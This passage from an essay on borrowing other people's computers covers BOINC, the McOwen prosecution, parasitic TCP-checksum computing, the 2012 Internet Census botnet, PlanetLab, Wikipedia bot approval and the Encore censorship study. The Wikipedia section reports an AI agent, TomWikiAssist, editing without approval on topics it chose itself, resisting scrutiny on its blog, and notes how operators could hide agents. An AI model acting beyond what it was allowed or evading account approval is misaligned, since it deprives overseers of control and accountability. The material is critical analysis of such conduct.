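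Running applications under a restricted account that cannot open the volunteer's files reduces the need for trust. This is the default on macOS and some versions of Linux, according to BOINC's security advice, which recommends that everyone check. *V-BOINC* (2013) describes a stronger arrangement, in which the client and everything it downloads run inside a virtual machine. If a faulty application ruins the virtual machine, the volunteer can delete that machine. This protection is still weaker than Tierra's, because the volunteer's computer could run a BOINC application that escaped.

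### Protecting the project from volunteers

Projects also have reason to distrust the results volunteers send back. An overheated processor can make errors, and some people fake results to climb the table of top contributors. BOINC therefore lets a project send each task to two unrelated computers and accept the result only if their answers agree. This at least halves the number of different tasks the volunteers can complete.

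*BOINC* (2019), a technical paper on the platform, describes a way to check results without running every task twice. The server counts how many results in a row each computer has got right. Once the count passes a threshold, the server sends only some of that computer's tasks to a second machine, and fewer as the count grows. If it checks one task in ten, a thousand tasks take about 1,100 runs instead of 2,000. At that rate, a cheat who sends in 20 false results has a 0.9^20 chance of escaping every check, or about 12 per cent. A cheat who first returns enough correct results has better odds, because the checks become rarer.

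Running the same task on two computers and comparing the results does not protect volunteers from a harmful application. If a project sent out a climate model that also read people's letters, both computers could return matching climate results, and the comparison would not reveal that the letters had been read.

### What a volunteer agrees to

Climateprediction.net and yoyo@home both tell volunteers that "the application programs may change from time to time." Volunteers therefore agree to support a project without approving each program it sends. This is sensible up to a point, because scientists have to fix errors and improve their models, and many volunteers would never answer if asked for fresh consent each time.

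A change in a project's purpose matters more than a change in its software. Suppose a woman joins a climate project in January, and in June it sends her a new rainfall model. The model needs more memory, but it stays within the limits she set, and the research is still what she signed up for. Now suppose the project begins selling forecasts to an insurance company. Her computer would run the new program in the same way, although she might never have agreed to that use. *The Menlo Report* holds that consent to one use does not cover another, which would require the project to ask her again.

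BOINC offers an even broader form of consent through its Science United service, where volunteers choose areas of science instead of projects. A volunteer who picks astronomy may therefore run programs for a group she has never heard of. Those programs were still written and signed by somebody, whereas nobody had read the code of the organisms that arrived at a Tierra server.

The volunteer takes on most of the risk. Folding@home warns that its client puts a sustained load on the processor, which raises power use and can make a thin laptop hot. Yoyo@home warns that some machines may overheat. Both projects disclaim liability for damage, as do climateprediction.net and the University of Oxford.

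### Who checks a project before people join

BOINC's website and client software show a list of projects that BOINC has vetted. BOINC's *Choosing and joining projects* says that Science United uses a smaller selection, limited to projects doing "what we view as science". These lists give newcomers some protection against obvious fraud. But joining a project still means trusting it with "the health and security of your computer and the privacy of your data", and BOINC tells volunteers to consider whether the project's applications might do damage and whether its security is good enough. Few volunteers can judge how well a university has secured its servers.

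The projects do not vet each other either. Climateprediction.net says it cannot vouch for the security or research of other BOINC projects, and yoyo@home warns people that they join other projects at their own risk. BOINC Synergy, a volunteers' site, lists 47 active projects, some with no institution behind them. One of these searches for amicable numbers, which are pairs where each number's proper divisors add up to the other. The site lists 13,766 volunteers for it.

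The policies of Folding@home, climateprediction.net and yoyo@home do not mention an ethics review board. Such boards exist to protect human subjects, and these projects study proteins, climates and numbers. The volunteers are more like people who lend equipment to a laboratory than like research subjects. Their main protection is that projects depend on their goodwill. BOINC's *Server security* warns researchers that a hacked project could spread malicious software to large numbers of computers, which would be "fatal to your project" and would seriously damage volunteer computing in general.

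### David McOwen and the college's computers

David McOwen was a systems administrator at DeKalb Technical College, a state-run college in Georgia. Early in 1999 he installed distributed.net's client on some of the college's computers to put their idle time towards RC5-64, a code-breaking challenge. The college suspended him in January 2000, and he resigned. That same month, the San Diego Supercomputer Center was issuing press releases about its own contribution to the challenge (Bonisteel, 2002, *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case*).

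In spring 2001, long after he had left, McOwen learned that Georgia's attorney general was investigating him. That autumn the state charged him with one count of computer theft and seven of computer trespass. He faced years in prison and a demand for hundreds of thousands of dollars, which the state calculated by assuming that the client used 59 cents' worth of the college's bandwidth every second.

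That estimate is hard to believe. At 59 cents a second, one day of continuous use would cost almost $51,000 and a year about $18.6 million. The state's total must therefore have covered less than three weeks of continuous use, although the client had been on the machines for about a year. The client also needed to send little data, since most of its work was calculation on the computer itself.

The case ended in January 2002, shortly before the trial was due. According to the Georgia Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (2002), McOwen pleaded guilty in open court to all eight felony counts. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation on each count, 80 hours of community service away from computers, and $2,100 in restitution to the college, which would have paid for about an hour at the state's own rate. Under Georgia's First Offender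 Act, he would not end up with a criminal record.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported McOwen, and one of its lawyers, Lee Tien, said the state should never have prosecuted him. Tien thought the case depended on whether McOwen had fair notice that the college prohibited the software, and that prosecutors would have struggled to prove he knew he wasn't authorised to install it. Because of the plea, no jury decided the question.

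McOwen's case shows the difference between being able to install a program and having permission to. His job gave him access to every machine he needed, but the computers belonged to the college, and nobody reported that it had agreed to lend them to distributed.net. San Diego took part in the same contest, but as an institution. Cohen, who was also an administrator on the machine he used at USC, had his department chairman's approval. If McOwen had written to his employer, he would probably have received either approval or a clear refusal, and either would have been better for him than what happened.

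The college could have handled it better too. An administrator who lends out idle computers without asking deserves a warning, and perhaps to be fired if he does it again. Threatening this one with prison seems out of proportion when nobody had accused him of reading files or breaking anything.

### Arithmetic on other people's web servers

McOwen worked for the owner of the computers. In August 2001, the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Hawoong Jeong and the computer scientists Vincent Freeh and Jay Brockman, all at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, announced that they had made strangers' web servers work on a mathematical problem. According to Science News, they described their method in *Nature* and called it parasitic computing. They had not asked the servers' owners, IT World Canada reported, but they had not needed to break into anything.

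Freeh explained in *Computing with the TCP checksum* that computers do a significant amount of computation just to exchange messages. Some of this computation checks messages for damage. The sender divides a message into 16-digit binary numbers, adds them up and attaches a value called a checksum, chosen so that the message and checksum together add up to sixteen ones. The receiver does the same addition. If the result is anything else, it treats the message as damaged and discards it without replying.

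The researchers put a possible solution to a logic problem in each message and attached a checksum that would match only if the solution was correct. A smaller version of their problem has four unknowns, each 0 or 1. Exactly one of *a* and *b* must be 1, and *c* and *d* must both be 1. The sender writes a 0 in front of each value and arranges them as two numbers, 0*a*0*c* and 0*b*0*d*. If exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1, the first two digits of the sum are 01. If *c* and *d* are both 1, the last two are 10. Every correct solution therefore adds up to 0110, and the sender attaches the checksum 1001, which brings the total to 1111.

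- The guess 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 0101 + 0001 = 0110. With the checksum, the total is 1111, and the server accepts the message.
- The guess 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 0101 + 0101 = 1010. With the checksum, the total is not 1111, and the server discards the message.

An accepted message goes on to the program that handles requests for web pages. The message makes no sense as a request, so the program sends back an error such as "page not found". For the researchers, this error meant that the guess was correct.

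Their example had 16 unknowns, so there were 2^16, or 65,536, possible solutions. They spread the guesses over several web servers in North America, Europe and Asia. Sometimes a correct guess got no reply because a message had gone missing or the damage test had failed. In trials, this happened at rates from about one in 100 to less than one in 17,000.

The burden on each server was tiny. The method used more computation than it gained, because sending and receiving a message takes hundreds of processor steps and the server did only a few additions in return. The researchers presented it as a proof of concept and warned that a heavier version could delay a server's normal work, much like an attack that floods it with traffic.

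The parasitic computing researchers defended their experiment by pointing out that it did not compromise the servers' security and used only the parts that owners had opened to the internet. They also noted that very few people volunteer for projects like SETI@home, and called their method an "ethically challenging alternative". Scientific American's *'Parasitic Computing' Can Use Your PC When You're Not Looking* also notes that SETI@home's participants have downloaded special software, while a parasitic computer needs neither the knowledge nor the consent of the computers' owners.

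The researchers' defence has some merit, because anyone who runs a public web server expects strangers to send it messages, including badly formed ones. The judges in the Morris case had asked whether he used sendmail and finger for their intended function. That question counts against the researchers, since a test for damaged messages is not meant for solving logic puzzles. But Morris used faults to take control of computers, while the Notre Dame messages left nothing behind and ended when the researchers stopped sending them.

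Server owners would have found it difficult to refuse this use of their machines, because the wrong guesses looked like damaged messages, which servers routinely discard, and a server that stopped checking for damage could not communicate properly. The researchers could have asked a few universities for permission to use their web servers, and the demonstration would have worked just as well. In *Asynchronous Distributed Genetic Algorithms with Javascript and JSON*, Merelo-Guervós, Castillo and colleagues (2024) knew of no open continuation of this work, "probably due to its inherent dangers".

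### Breeding programs in visitors' browsers

A web browser is a better place to borrow computing time than a server's check for damaged data, because browsers already run programs that websites send them. In *Unwitting distributed genetic programming via asynchronous JavaScript and XML*, Klein and Spector (2007) used this for genetic programming, which breeds programs to solve a problem. Scoring the candidate programs takes most of the time, and their system did all the scoring in the browsers of people who visited a web page.

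When someone opened the page, the browser loaded a script that tested candidate programs and exchanged data with the website in the background. Visitors did not have to install or click anything, and Klein and Spector wrote that visitors might take part "possibly even unknowingly". The system was a proof of concept, which they said people could easily add to existing web pages. In October 2007, Spector announced in *PushScript 0.1 now available* that anyone could download the source code of the language the system used.

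The evolving code ran on strangers' computers, but the browser confined it. The script could communicate only with the website it came from, and it stopped when the visitor closed the page. While the page was open, it used some of the visitor's processor time and electricity and may have slowed the computer. Visitors who didn't know the program was running had no reason to stop it.

Klein and Spector's practical justification was that genetic programming often needs a great deal of computing power to succeed, most systems for borrowing that power require people to install software, and browsers have unused capacity. All of this is true, but it doesn't explain why the page could not have carried a notice.

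Merelo-Guervós and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which visitors knew what they were joining. People joined by opening a page about the experiment and clicking a button. The researchers advertised it by email, on Twitter and on a blog, and a popular Spanish blog picked it up. Several hundred machines took part over several days. Most stayed only briefly, and the median run used between eight and nine machines, mostly one after another. At best, the visitors' machines together worked 3.7 times as fast as one average computer, and a typical run was no faster than a single machine.

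These figures show that researchers can recruit browsers openly but may gain little from it. A site that hid the work might keep more visitors for longer, but it would still lose them whenever they moved to another page. A project that needed a lot of computing power could ask volunteers to install BOINC, as *Increasing GP Computing Power via Volunteer Computing* (2008) proposed for genetic programming.

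The best defence of Klein and Spector is that websites routinely give browsers unannounced work. Pan (2017), in *Gray Computing*, mentions checking forms and drawing animations, and argues that there is no clear line between the tasks a site should and should not hand to its visitors. A fairly good rule of thumb is that a site should ask first when the work does not serve the visitor. Someone filling in a form wants the site to notice a missing postcode, but gets nothing from testing somebody else's candidate programs.

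Some commercial sites soon began using visitors' browsers, without asking, to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that earn digital money for the site's owner. The mining scripts used visitors' computers much as Klein and Spector's script had, but for a less sympathetic purpose. *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* (2018) reports that one of these programs, MineCrunch, ran only 1.5 times slower than ordinary mining software, according to its developers. It also describes legal trouble over browser mining, including action by New Jersey's attorney general in 2015.

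### The Internet Census of 2012

In March 2013 an anonymous researcher published a scan of the whole internet, made with about 420,000 devices that belonged to other people. Most were home routers and television set-top boxes. Their owners or manufacturers had left them open to anyone who tried a username and password such as "root" and "root", or no password at all.

*Internet Census 2012*, the researcher's report, begins with a calculation much like the one for a worm. Suppose 100,000 open devices are scattered among 3.6 billion addresses, or one in every 36,000. A device that tries ten addresses a second scans 36,000 in an hour, so it finds one other open device. If each device found starts searching too, the number doubles every hour and passes 90,000 after 16.5 hours.

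A trial confirmed that this could work. The researcher uploaded a small program to some open devices and set it to run on each new open device it found. A complete search took about one night, and the researcher halted the automatic spread at roughly 30,000 devices. In the full system, the copies looked for open devices and reported them to a central server, which then installed the program. This made the network easier to control than a worm, because the copies did not spread on their own.

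The devices ran the scans from March to December 2012. They sent 52 billion simple requests to see which addresses would answer, and about 4 trillion further messages to find out what services each address offered. This averages about 1,100 messages per internet address, so the census also placed a small burden on everyone who received them.

The researcher took more care than most people who break into computers:

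- The program ran at the lowest priority, and a watchdog stopped it if something went wrong.
- Each device could try only about ten addresses a second.
- The researcher left out rare types of device, to avoid industrial controls and other critical equipment.
- The program ignored the traffic passing through a router and the computers behind it.
- It changed no passwords, stopped by itself after a while and disappeared when someone restarted the device.
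- A text file on each device described the project and gave an email address.

Some of these precautions protected owners less than they appear to. Few people log in to a router and read its files. Restarting a device removed the program, but the researcher rescanned every address each day and reinstalled it wherever it was missing. An owner could refuse permanently only by setting a proper password, and most owners who knew to do that would not have been in the census.

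The researcher also went beyond scanning. While testing on a few thousand randomly chosen devices, the researcher found that a malicious program called Aidra was spreading through the same open logins. The researcher then had the census program close the login service on each device until the next restart, which locked out Aidra but also any owner who used that service. As with Welchia, someone had defended strangers' machines without asking the owners. Other devices were too limited to run the program, so the researcher had the bigger ones log in to them and trace routes across the internet, explaining in the report that "it was a fun idea".

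In the report, the researcher gives as justification that other researchers would find the data useful and that publicity might make people take default passwords more seriously. The researcher also admits to not wanting to spend a lifetime wondering "how much fun it could have been", and that "we" in the report refers to one person.

*internet census 2012 thoughts* (2013), by the security company Rapid7, acknowledged the census researcher's good intentions and called the network one of the few of its kind built with precautions against disturbing the devices. But Mark Schloesser, a researcher at Rapid7, told SecurityWeek that the method was "highly illegal in most countries". The census researcher answered that no devices had been harmed.

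Nobody else could check that, because one anonymous person had designed the safeguards, watched the program run and decided when it should end. The owners of the 420,000 devices did not know whom to contact if a router malfunctioned. The researcher probably tried to avoid harm, but good intentions are easier to trust when the people responsible identify themselves, as Shoch did the morning after the Xerox worm crashed and as every university-backed BOINC project does.

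The researcher released the scan results to the public but withheld the program's source code because others might misuse it. That August, Shukla (2013) told a conference of network operators that the list of devices had also been kept private. Publishing the list would have given criminals hundreds of thousands of machines to break into, but without it, owners still could not look up whether their routers had been used.

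## Platforms that admit other people's programs: PlanetLab and Wikipedia

PlanetLab, a worldwide network of computers for research, and Wikipedia both let outsiders' programs work on their systems, under written rules about who may run a program and who answers for it. Someone who received strange messages from PlanetLab could look up the researcher responsible, while the owners of the routers in the 2012 census could complain only to an anonymous email address.

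### How an experiment reached many machines

PlanetLab began in March 2002, when 30 researchers met at Intel's laboratory in Berkeley, California, and Intel offered to buy the first 100 servers. Larry Peterson of Princeton University, who led the project, describes its history in Systems Approach's *It's Been a Fun Ride* (2020). Universities and companies then added their own machines. The network eventually reached 1,353 servers at 717 sites in 48 countries, according to Schwarz's *How a band of engineers anticipated the cloud and remade the internet* (2026).

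An institution that joined PlanetLab usually contributed two or three servers, and in return its researchers could use servers across the network. Members gave whole servers and let PlanetLab's staff administer them, whereas volunteers for projects like SETI@home lent spare time on computers they controlled.

By 2006 more than 300 organisations owned machines in the network, and more than 300 research groups wanted to use them. If every group had needed an agreement with every owner, there would have been 90,000 agreements. Peterson, Bavier and colleagues (2006), in *Experiences Building PlanetLab*, explain that an operations centre called PlanetLab Central acted as an intermediary that both sides trusted, which cut the number to about 600. An experiment started like this:

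1. PlanetLab Central checked the institution, which signed a membership agreement.
2. A principal investigator there, typically a professor, approved an account for the researcher.
3. PlanetLab Central set up a "slice" for the experiment, meaning a group of virtual machines on different servers.
4. Each server regularly asked PlanetLab Central which slices it should run, and created a virtual machine for each new one.
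5. The researcher logged in with a cryptographic key and installed the program.

None of these steps required anyone to read the program. PlanetLab approved people and then limited what their programs could use.

The limits took some time to get right. At first, a slice running 400 threads (tasks that a program runs side by side) got 400 times as much processor time as a slice running one. From 2004, the servers divided the time fairly between slices. In the 2006 version, a slice received 32 tokens a second and used one for each millisecond it ran, which guaranteed it about 3 per cent of the processor's time. It could run for longer if other slices left time unused.

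A slice also had a daily quota of data it could send at full speed. If the quota was 16 gigabytes, a slice that used it up was limited to 1.5 megabits a second until midnight. When a server's memory was nearly full, a watchdog program reset whichever slice was using the most. It did this 200 times in the two weeks before one conference deadline.

These limits applied to each server separately. A slice sending 1.5 megabits a second from each of 500 servers could direct 750 megabits a second at a single target. Anderson and Roscoe, in *Learning from PlanetLab*, warned that a novice could flood somebody's network this way by accident. Thomas Ray had made a similar mistake with Tierra, limiting each organism's traffic but not the total.

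### Who answered for an experiment

The membership agreement made the researcher and the researcher's home institution responsible for a slice, wherever it ran. If a student at Brown University caused trouble from a server in Tokyo, Brown was responsible. PlanetLab's acceptable use policy required researchers to attach their identity to each slice and banned them from obscuring the records of what it did. It also suggested that researchers ask themselves what their own network administrator would say if they ran the experiment at their own institution.

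PlanetLab relied on professors, its principal investigators, to check who used their accounts. In *Securing the PlanetLab Distributed Testbed*, Brett, Bowman and colleagues found evidence that busy investigators were sharing their passwords, so an approved account might show only that somebody knew an investigator's password.

The institutions that hosted the servers had less say over what ran on them. Under PlanetLab's *Hosting Requirements*, they had to put the servers outside their firewalls and leave the traffic unfiltered. According to Peterson and colleagues, a site could in theory block a particular experiment, but PlanetLab deliberately didn't advertise this, because it wanted to "unionize" researchers so that a site would take all of their experiments or none. Anderson and Roscoe, who had also helped design PlanetLab, wrote that an owner could not bar an experiment at all, which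 was true in practice for any site that didn't know about the option.

PlanetLab also got permission in a questionable way. Peterson recalls in his farewell post that the project made a "happy mistake" early on by seeking permission to install servers from each university's vice president for research instead of the chief information officer, who was responsible for the university's computers. By the time the security staff understood what was happening, it was too late for them to refuse.

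The universities had authorised the servers, but the people who would have to deal with complaints had not agreed to anything. The sites did not understand the risks either. Peterson (2008) admits in *Understanding and Resolving Conflicts on PlanetLab* that virtually none of them knew what hosting involved until complaints arrived.

People outside PlanetLab did not have to agree before an experiment contacted their computers, but PlanetLab blocked their addresses if they later asked to be left alone. Peterson argued that anyone who connects a machine to the public internet accepts that strangers will try to contact it.

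JANET, the network that connects British universities, took a narrower view. It relied on a UK court decision suggesting that connecting a machine does not authorise every kind of traffic, although advertising a service authorises reasonable attempts to use it. JANET asked PlanetLab to keep experiments on British servers from probing machines at random. I think JANET was right, because home computer owners, unlike web server owners, do not expect strangers to request pages from their machines.

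Opting out of PlanetLab's traffic also took some effort. Linsalata (2012), a network operator, wrote to the NANOG mailing list that the traffic was not malicious and that PlanetLab's staff had answered his complaint. He still wanted a database where operators could add their own networks to stop the traffic automatically.

### Tracing a complaint

PlanetLab's servers labelled every outgoing packet with the slice that had sent it. Every five minutes, a program on each server summarised which slices had communicated with which addresses, and the server published these summaries on its own web page. A network administrator who noticed odd traffic could search the page for the address that had received it and find the researcher's email address. PlanetLab's support team received a copy of complaints made through its website.

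The records identified a slice, so staff could suspend one experiment and leave the others on that server running. In 2006, more than 50 slices had a program on a typical server.

Many complaints were about trivial incidents. One site threatened legal action after receiving three packets. But others were justified, such as the abuse reports that 19 sites sent about a faulty measurement experiment started on 15 March 2005. The experiment ran for only 21 hours, according to PlanetLab's records, but reports kept arriving for two weeks. *Using PlanetLab for Network Research* (Spring, Peterson and colleagues, 2005) advised researchers to "test locally and start slow", first on their own machine and then on a few servers. It also asked them to tell the support staff what they planned and how to recognise the traffic.

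PlanetLab's *Security Notice* lists complaints from 2007 to 2009 and what the staff did about them. In July 2008, to test a system for speeding up BitTorrent, a method of sharing files, under realistic conditions, researchers at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan joined some popular file-sharing groups. In doing so, they helped distribute the film *The Dark Knight*. When the complaint reached Princeton, PlanetLab immediately suspended the slice. It then disabled the whole site, and the principal investigator had to appeal to get it back.

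This was hard on any colleagues there who had nothing to do with the film, but it gave professors everywhere a reason to supervise their students. When an experiment from Columbia University also distributed copyrighted material that November, PlanetLab disabled only the slice and told the researcher to redesign the experiment.

Staff could also use the records to clear researchers. In August 2009 a company called the Video Protection Alliance accused several sites of sharing pornographic films. Peterson (2009) told the sites by email that the traffic logs showed no such transfers. Staff had also searched the servers' files and questioned the researchers who used BitTorrent. They found only that CoralCDN, an experimental service that relayed web pages, had passed on pages listing where people could find the films. Three days later, a network manager at the University of North Carolina asked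 whether one of the complaints was genuine, because the company was asking on its website for $40 "to leave you alone". Peterson replied that the complaint was a known false alarm.

### Stopping everything at once

PlanetLab's staff could also take back control of a server. Each server started from a CD, which an intruder could not alter over the network, and then fetched instructions from PlanetLab Central. Staff could make a server restart by sending it a packet containing that machine's unique secret code. They could also start it in a safe mode that ran no experiments and accepted connections only from administrators.

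They needed this when an intruder used a stolen key to take full control of a large number of servers. Brett and colleagues report that staff forced the whole network into safe mode within ten minutes. The restart code was in the operating system, underneath the experiments, so it did not depend on any experiment behaving properly. In that respect it was better than the Xerox stop packet. The restart code still needed a working network connection, and PlanetLab later recommended that sites install power switches that staff could operate remotely.

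After the break-in, PlanetLab gave slices an expiry date so that a forgotten experiment would stop. Some users responded with a contest to create the longest-lived slice.

### Why PlanetLab closed

PlanetLab shut down in the United States at the end of May 2020. In his farewell post, Peterson recalled FBI subpoenas and web users who threatened to call the sheriff, but he did not blame them for the closure, saying only that the last major group of users, Measurement Lab, had moved to new infrastructure.

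Measurement Lab (M-Lab), which lets people test their internet connections, had practical reasons to leave PlanetLab. M-Lab explained that PlanetLab's method of separating experiments tied its servers to an old version of Linux, while newer tools did the same job without modifying the operating system. More than a decade earlier, Anderson and Roscoe had observed that a quarter of PlanetLab's servers were offline at any time and that their owners could still use everyone else's. The European branch stayed open after 2020, and in April 2026 PlanetLab Europe (2026) announced that it had moved to a new platform, PlanetLab V3.

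### How Wikipedia approves a bot

On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that edits pages without a person approving each edit. It usually runs on its operator's own computer, so Wikipedia cannot limit its memory or inspect its files. What Wikipedia can control is the account that the bot uses. The English-language Wikipedia requires approval for nearly all bots, and the process is public:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot and names the person's account that is responsible for it.
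2. The operator files a request that describes the task, how many pages it will affect and how often the bot will run.
3. Other editors ask questions or object.
4. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, can authorise a trial, often of about 50 edits. The operator then posts the results for others to inspect.
5. The group approves the task, rejects it or asks for another trial.
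6. An approved account receives a bot label, which marks its edits in lists of recent changes.

Approval covers only the stated task. A bot with permission to repair links needs a new request before it can start correcting spelling.

Wikipedia's guidelines suggest that bots make about one edit every ten seconds for routine work and one every five seconds for urgent work. At the slower rate, a faulty bot could damage 8,640 pages in a day, but in a trial limited to 50 edits it could damage at most 50. If a bot causes problems after its trial, any administrator can block its account without asking the Bot Approvals Group first.

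HagermanBot, an approved bot proposed in 2006 by an editor called Hagerman, added a name and date to comments that people had left unsigned on discussion pages. It did this simple task correctly, but some editors complained because they had chosen not to sign. Hagerman gave them a way to opt out, and Wikipedia later adopted a general notice that editors can use to keep compliant bots off a page. A trial of a few dozen edits can show that a bot works, but it may not reach the people who would object to the bot.

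Approval failed more seriously with Anybot, which in 2009 created thousands of short articles about algae from a scientific database. Editors who knew the subject found errors throughout, and Wikipedia deleted the articles. A programmer who checks 50 sample articles can confirm that a bot puts its text in the right place, but would need a biologist's knowledge to notice that an alga is in the wrong family.

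### AI agents and AI-written articles

AI models made it much easier to produce articles that look correct. In August 2025 Wikipedia's editors agreed to let administrators quickly delete pages with clear signs that nobody had checked the AI's work, such as references that do not exist. Later that year they adopted a guideline against using AI to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they restricted the use of AI to write or rewrite articles, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. Republic World's *Wikipedia Banned an AI Bot from Writing Articles* gives their reasons as accuracy, sourcing and editorial integrity.

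That same month, editors discovered an AI agent working under the name TomWikiAssist. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, a program that let it work on its own. Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia, but it wrote articles on subjects it chose, such as AI governance, and published its changes without anyone approving them.

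Malwarebytes reported that a volunteer called SecretSpectre noticed signs of AI writing in one article and asked about it. The agent replied that it was an AI. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent also wrote on its user page that it took responsibility for checking its sources. Wikipedia's rules put that responsibility on the operator, because editors can ask a person to repair any damage and a person has a reputation to lose.

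One editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account for running a bot without approval.

The string worked quickly, but like the Xerox stop packet, it depended on the program it was meant to stop. It would not affect an agent built on a different company's model, and an operator could filter it out before it reached Claude. The block was more reliable because Wikipedia's own servers enforced it, but it stopped only the edits. The agent kept running on Jacobs's side and went on to publish blog posts about its treatment.

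In one post the agent conceded, "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair". Gizmodo reports that the agent also complained on its blog that its edits had been accurate and that nothing had prompted the block. It objected to editors asking whether its owner had told it to edit, which it called "not a policy question". On Wikipedia it is a policy question, because the editors needed to know who was responsible for the account.

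### Are the rules worth the trouble?

The best argument for Wikipedia's rules is that an agent can write articles much faster than volunteers can check them. Suppose an agent produces an article in five minutes and a careful editor needs an hour to check its references. Twelve editors would then have to work continuously to keep up with one agent. With an approval rule, editors can block the account before examining its articles, without having to prove that any particular article is wrong.

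Jacobs thought the editors were refusing to face a new technology. Beutler Ink reports that he described them as "quite disoriented and terrified" of his agent. He has a point that the process suits old-fashioned bots better than AI agents. Volunteers run it, it can take weeks, and operators must propose a specific task. A committee could not test "edit Wikipedia" with 50 edits, because the next 50 might be about something completely different. An operator could still propose a narrower task, such as having an agent find replacements for dead links, and the committee could judge that in the usual way.

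The rules are also easy to evade. According to ForkLog, the editor who blocked TomWikiAssist told reporters that Wikipedia had been lucky that this agent operated openly, and that others have reasons to hide what they are. An operator can avoid the approval process by using an ordinary account, having the agent edit slowly and telling it to deny being an AI. Fred Cohen had made a similar complaint about bans on virus research, which he said restrained only trustworthy people. But rules that stop only careless and honest operators still prevent some damage, and honest operators can learn from them whom to ask for approval.

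### What each host could check and stop

PlanetLab knew much more about its users than Wikipedia does. An institution vouched for each researcher, and PlanetLab could report misconduct to that institution. Wikipedia may know a bot operator only by a pseudonym, and someone who loses one account can open another. Wikipedia could hardly adopt PlanetLab's system without giving up the principle that almost anyone may edit.

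Mistakes are easier to repair on Wikipedia than they were on PlanetLab. Wikipedia's page histories record which account made each edit, and any editor can usually reverse one. PlanetLab could trace a packet to a researcher but could not take it back once it had reached somebody's network. It therefore had more reason than Wikipedia to insist on a supervised trial, yet it mostly left testing to the researchers. If PlanetLab had limited every new experiment to five servers for the first day, the faulty experiment of March 2005 might have annoyed far fewer people.

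PlanetLab had more power than Wikipedia to stop a program, because its staff controlled the servers the program ran on. The staff could suspend a slice on every server, and a host site could unplug its own servers if the staff were slow to act. Wikipedia's administrators can only block a bot from the site. Like Wikipedia bots, most AI agents that work on other people's websites run elsewhere, so a website can block an agent but needs the operator to turn it off.

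## What ethics review boards approved: Encore, the Linux patches and the Reddit bots

PlanetLab and Wikipedia decided for themselves which programs to admit. A university researcher may also have to go to an ethics review board, which is meant to protect people whether or not they own the computers involved. Boards in the United States and Switzerland cleared three experiments that later caused an outcry. One used other people's web browsers, one sent faulty code to Linux developers, and one posted AI-written comments on a discussion forum. The Linux researchers asked the board only after they had finished.

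### What a board looks at

An ethics review board typically includes scientists, non-scientists and members of the local community, according to UCF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the United States, the board first decides whether a project counts as human-subject research. The Common Rule, the federal regulation that boards apply, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either identifiable private information or data through intervention or interaction with that person, as Narayanan and Zevenbergen explain in *No Encore for Encore?*. Interaction is enough even if the data are neither private nor identifiable, according to Lehigh University's *IRB Frequently Asked Questions*.

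Whether a study counts as human-subject research depends on whom the data are about, which may have little to do with who could get hurt. A psychologist who asks ten students how they slept is doing human-subject research. An engineer who sends a test message to every home router in the country may not be, even if the message crashes some routers and cuts off somebody's telephone, because she records only how the routers respond.

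Ethics review boards mostly deal with medicine and social science, and Narayanan and Zevenbergen report "mutual confusion" when boards encounter computing projects. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel proposed treating a computing experiment as research on people if it would no longer be useful had a random process, instead of a human, produced the data.

### The four Menlo principles

The *Menlo Report* was an attempt to give computing researchers something better suited to their work. The US Department of Homeland Security set up the group that wrote it, in response to ethical failures in computer security research, according to Bit by Bit's *6.4 Four principles*, part of a textbook on social research. Three of its principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, which dealt with medical and behavioural studies, and the fourth is new. For the engineer with the router message, they would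 mean roughly this:

- Respect for persons: she works out who might be affected, including people who merely depend on a router, and gets their consent or justifies doing without it.
- Beneficence: she weighs the likely harm against the benefit, looks for a safer method, such as testing routers in a laboratory, and prepares to help if something breaks.
- Justice: she does not pick a poor country because its people are least likely to complain. Those who bear the risk should also share in the benefit.
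- Respect for law and public interest: she checks the laws that apply, is open about her methods and answers for the results.

Bit by Bit's *6.4.4 Respect for Law and Public Interest* suggests asking, as a rule of thumb for openness, whether you would be comfortable seeing your procedures on the front page of your home town newspaper. Complying with the law is harder when research runs on a network. An engineer can look up the law in one country, but as Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out, a small research group cannot do this for every country.

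### Encore

In 2014 Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, then both at Georgia Tech, began using strangers' browsers to find out which websites governments were blocking. Other projects asked volunteers to install software, and few people did. Burnett and Feamster (2015), in *Encore*, describe a method that needed only a visit to a web page:

1. The owner of a website added one line of code to a page.
2. When someone opened the page, the browser fetched a small task from Encore's server.
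3. The task made the browser request something from a site that a government might be blocking, such as a tiny image, which stayed hidden.
4. The browser told Encore whether the image had loaded.

Browsers generally stop one website from reading another's content, but they let a page display an image from another site and detect whether it loaded. Encore therefore did not have to break into any devices, unlike the 2012 Internet Census.

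A failed request proves little on its own, because images also fail to load on bad connections. Burnett and Feamster assumed that without censorship at least 70 per cent of requests would succeed. If *n* requests from a country produced *x* successes, they counted the site as blocked there when

Pr[Binomial(*n*, 0.7) ≤ *x*] ≤ 0.05

and the site passed the same test elsewhere. With 20 requests from one country, ten or fewer successes would be enough. This kind of test needs plenty of visitors in every country, which is why the researchers were so reluctant to lose any by asking permission.

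The Encore researchers recorded 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China, Iran, Pakistan and Egypt. At least 17 website owners had installed the code, and probably many more, since three-quarters of the measurements came from unidentified sites. The researchers did not know everywhere their code was running, but they could stop it because every browser had to get its task from their server.

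The obvious danger was that a government might notice someone's browser requesting a banned page. When collection began in March 2014, Encore tested over 300 addresses, which Narayanan and Zevenbergen say came from a list kept by Herdict, a project that tracks blocked sites. Many sites on such lists belong to human rights and press freedom groups. Within days of starting, the team began discussing the ethics with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. On 5 May, it cut the list to a few sites out of ethical concern. The published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers already contact all the time because so many pages carry their buttons and videos.

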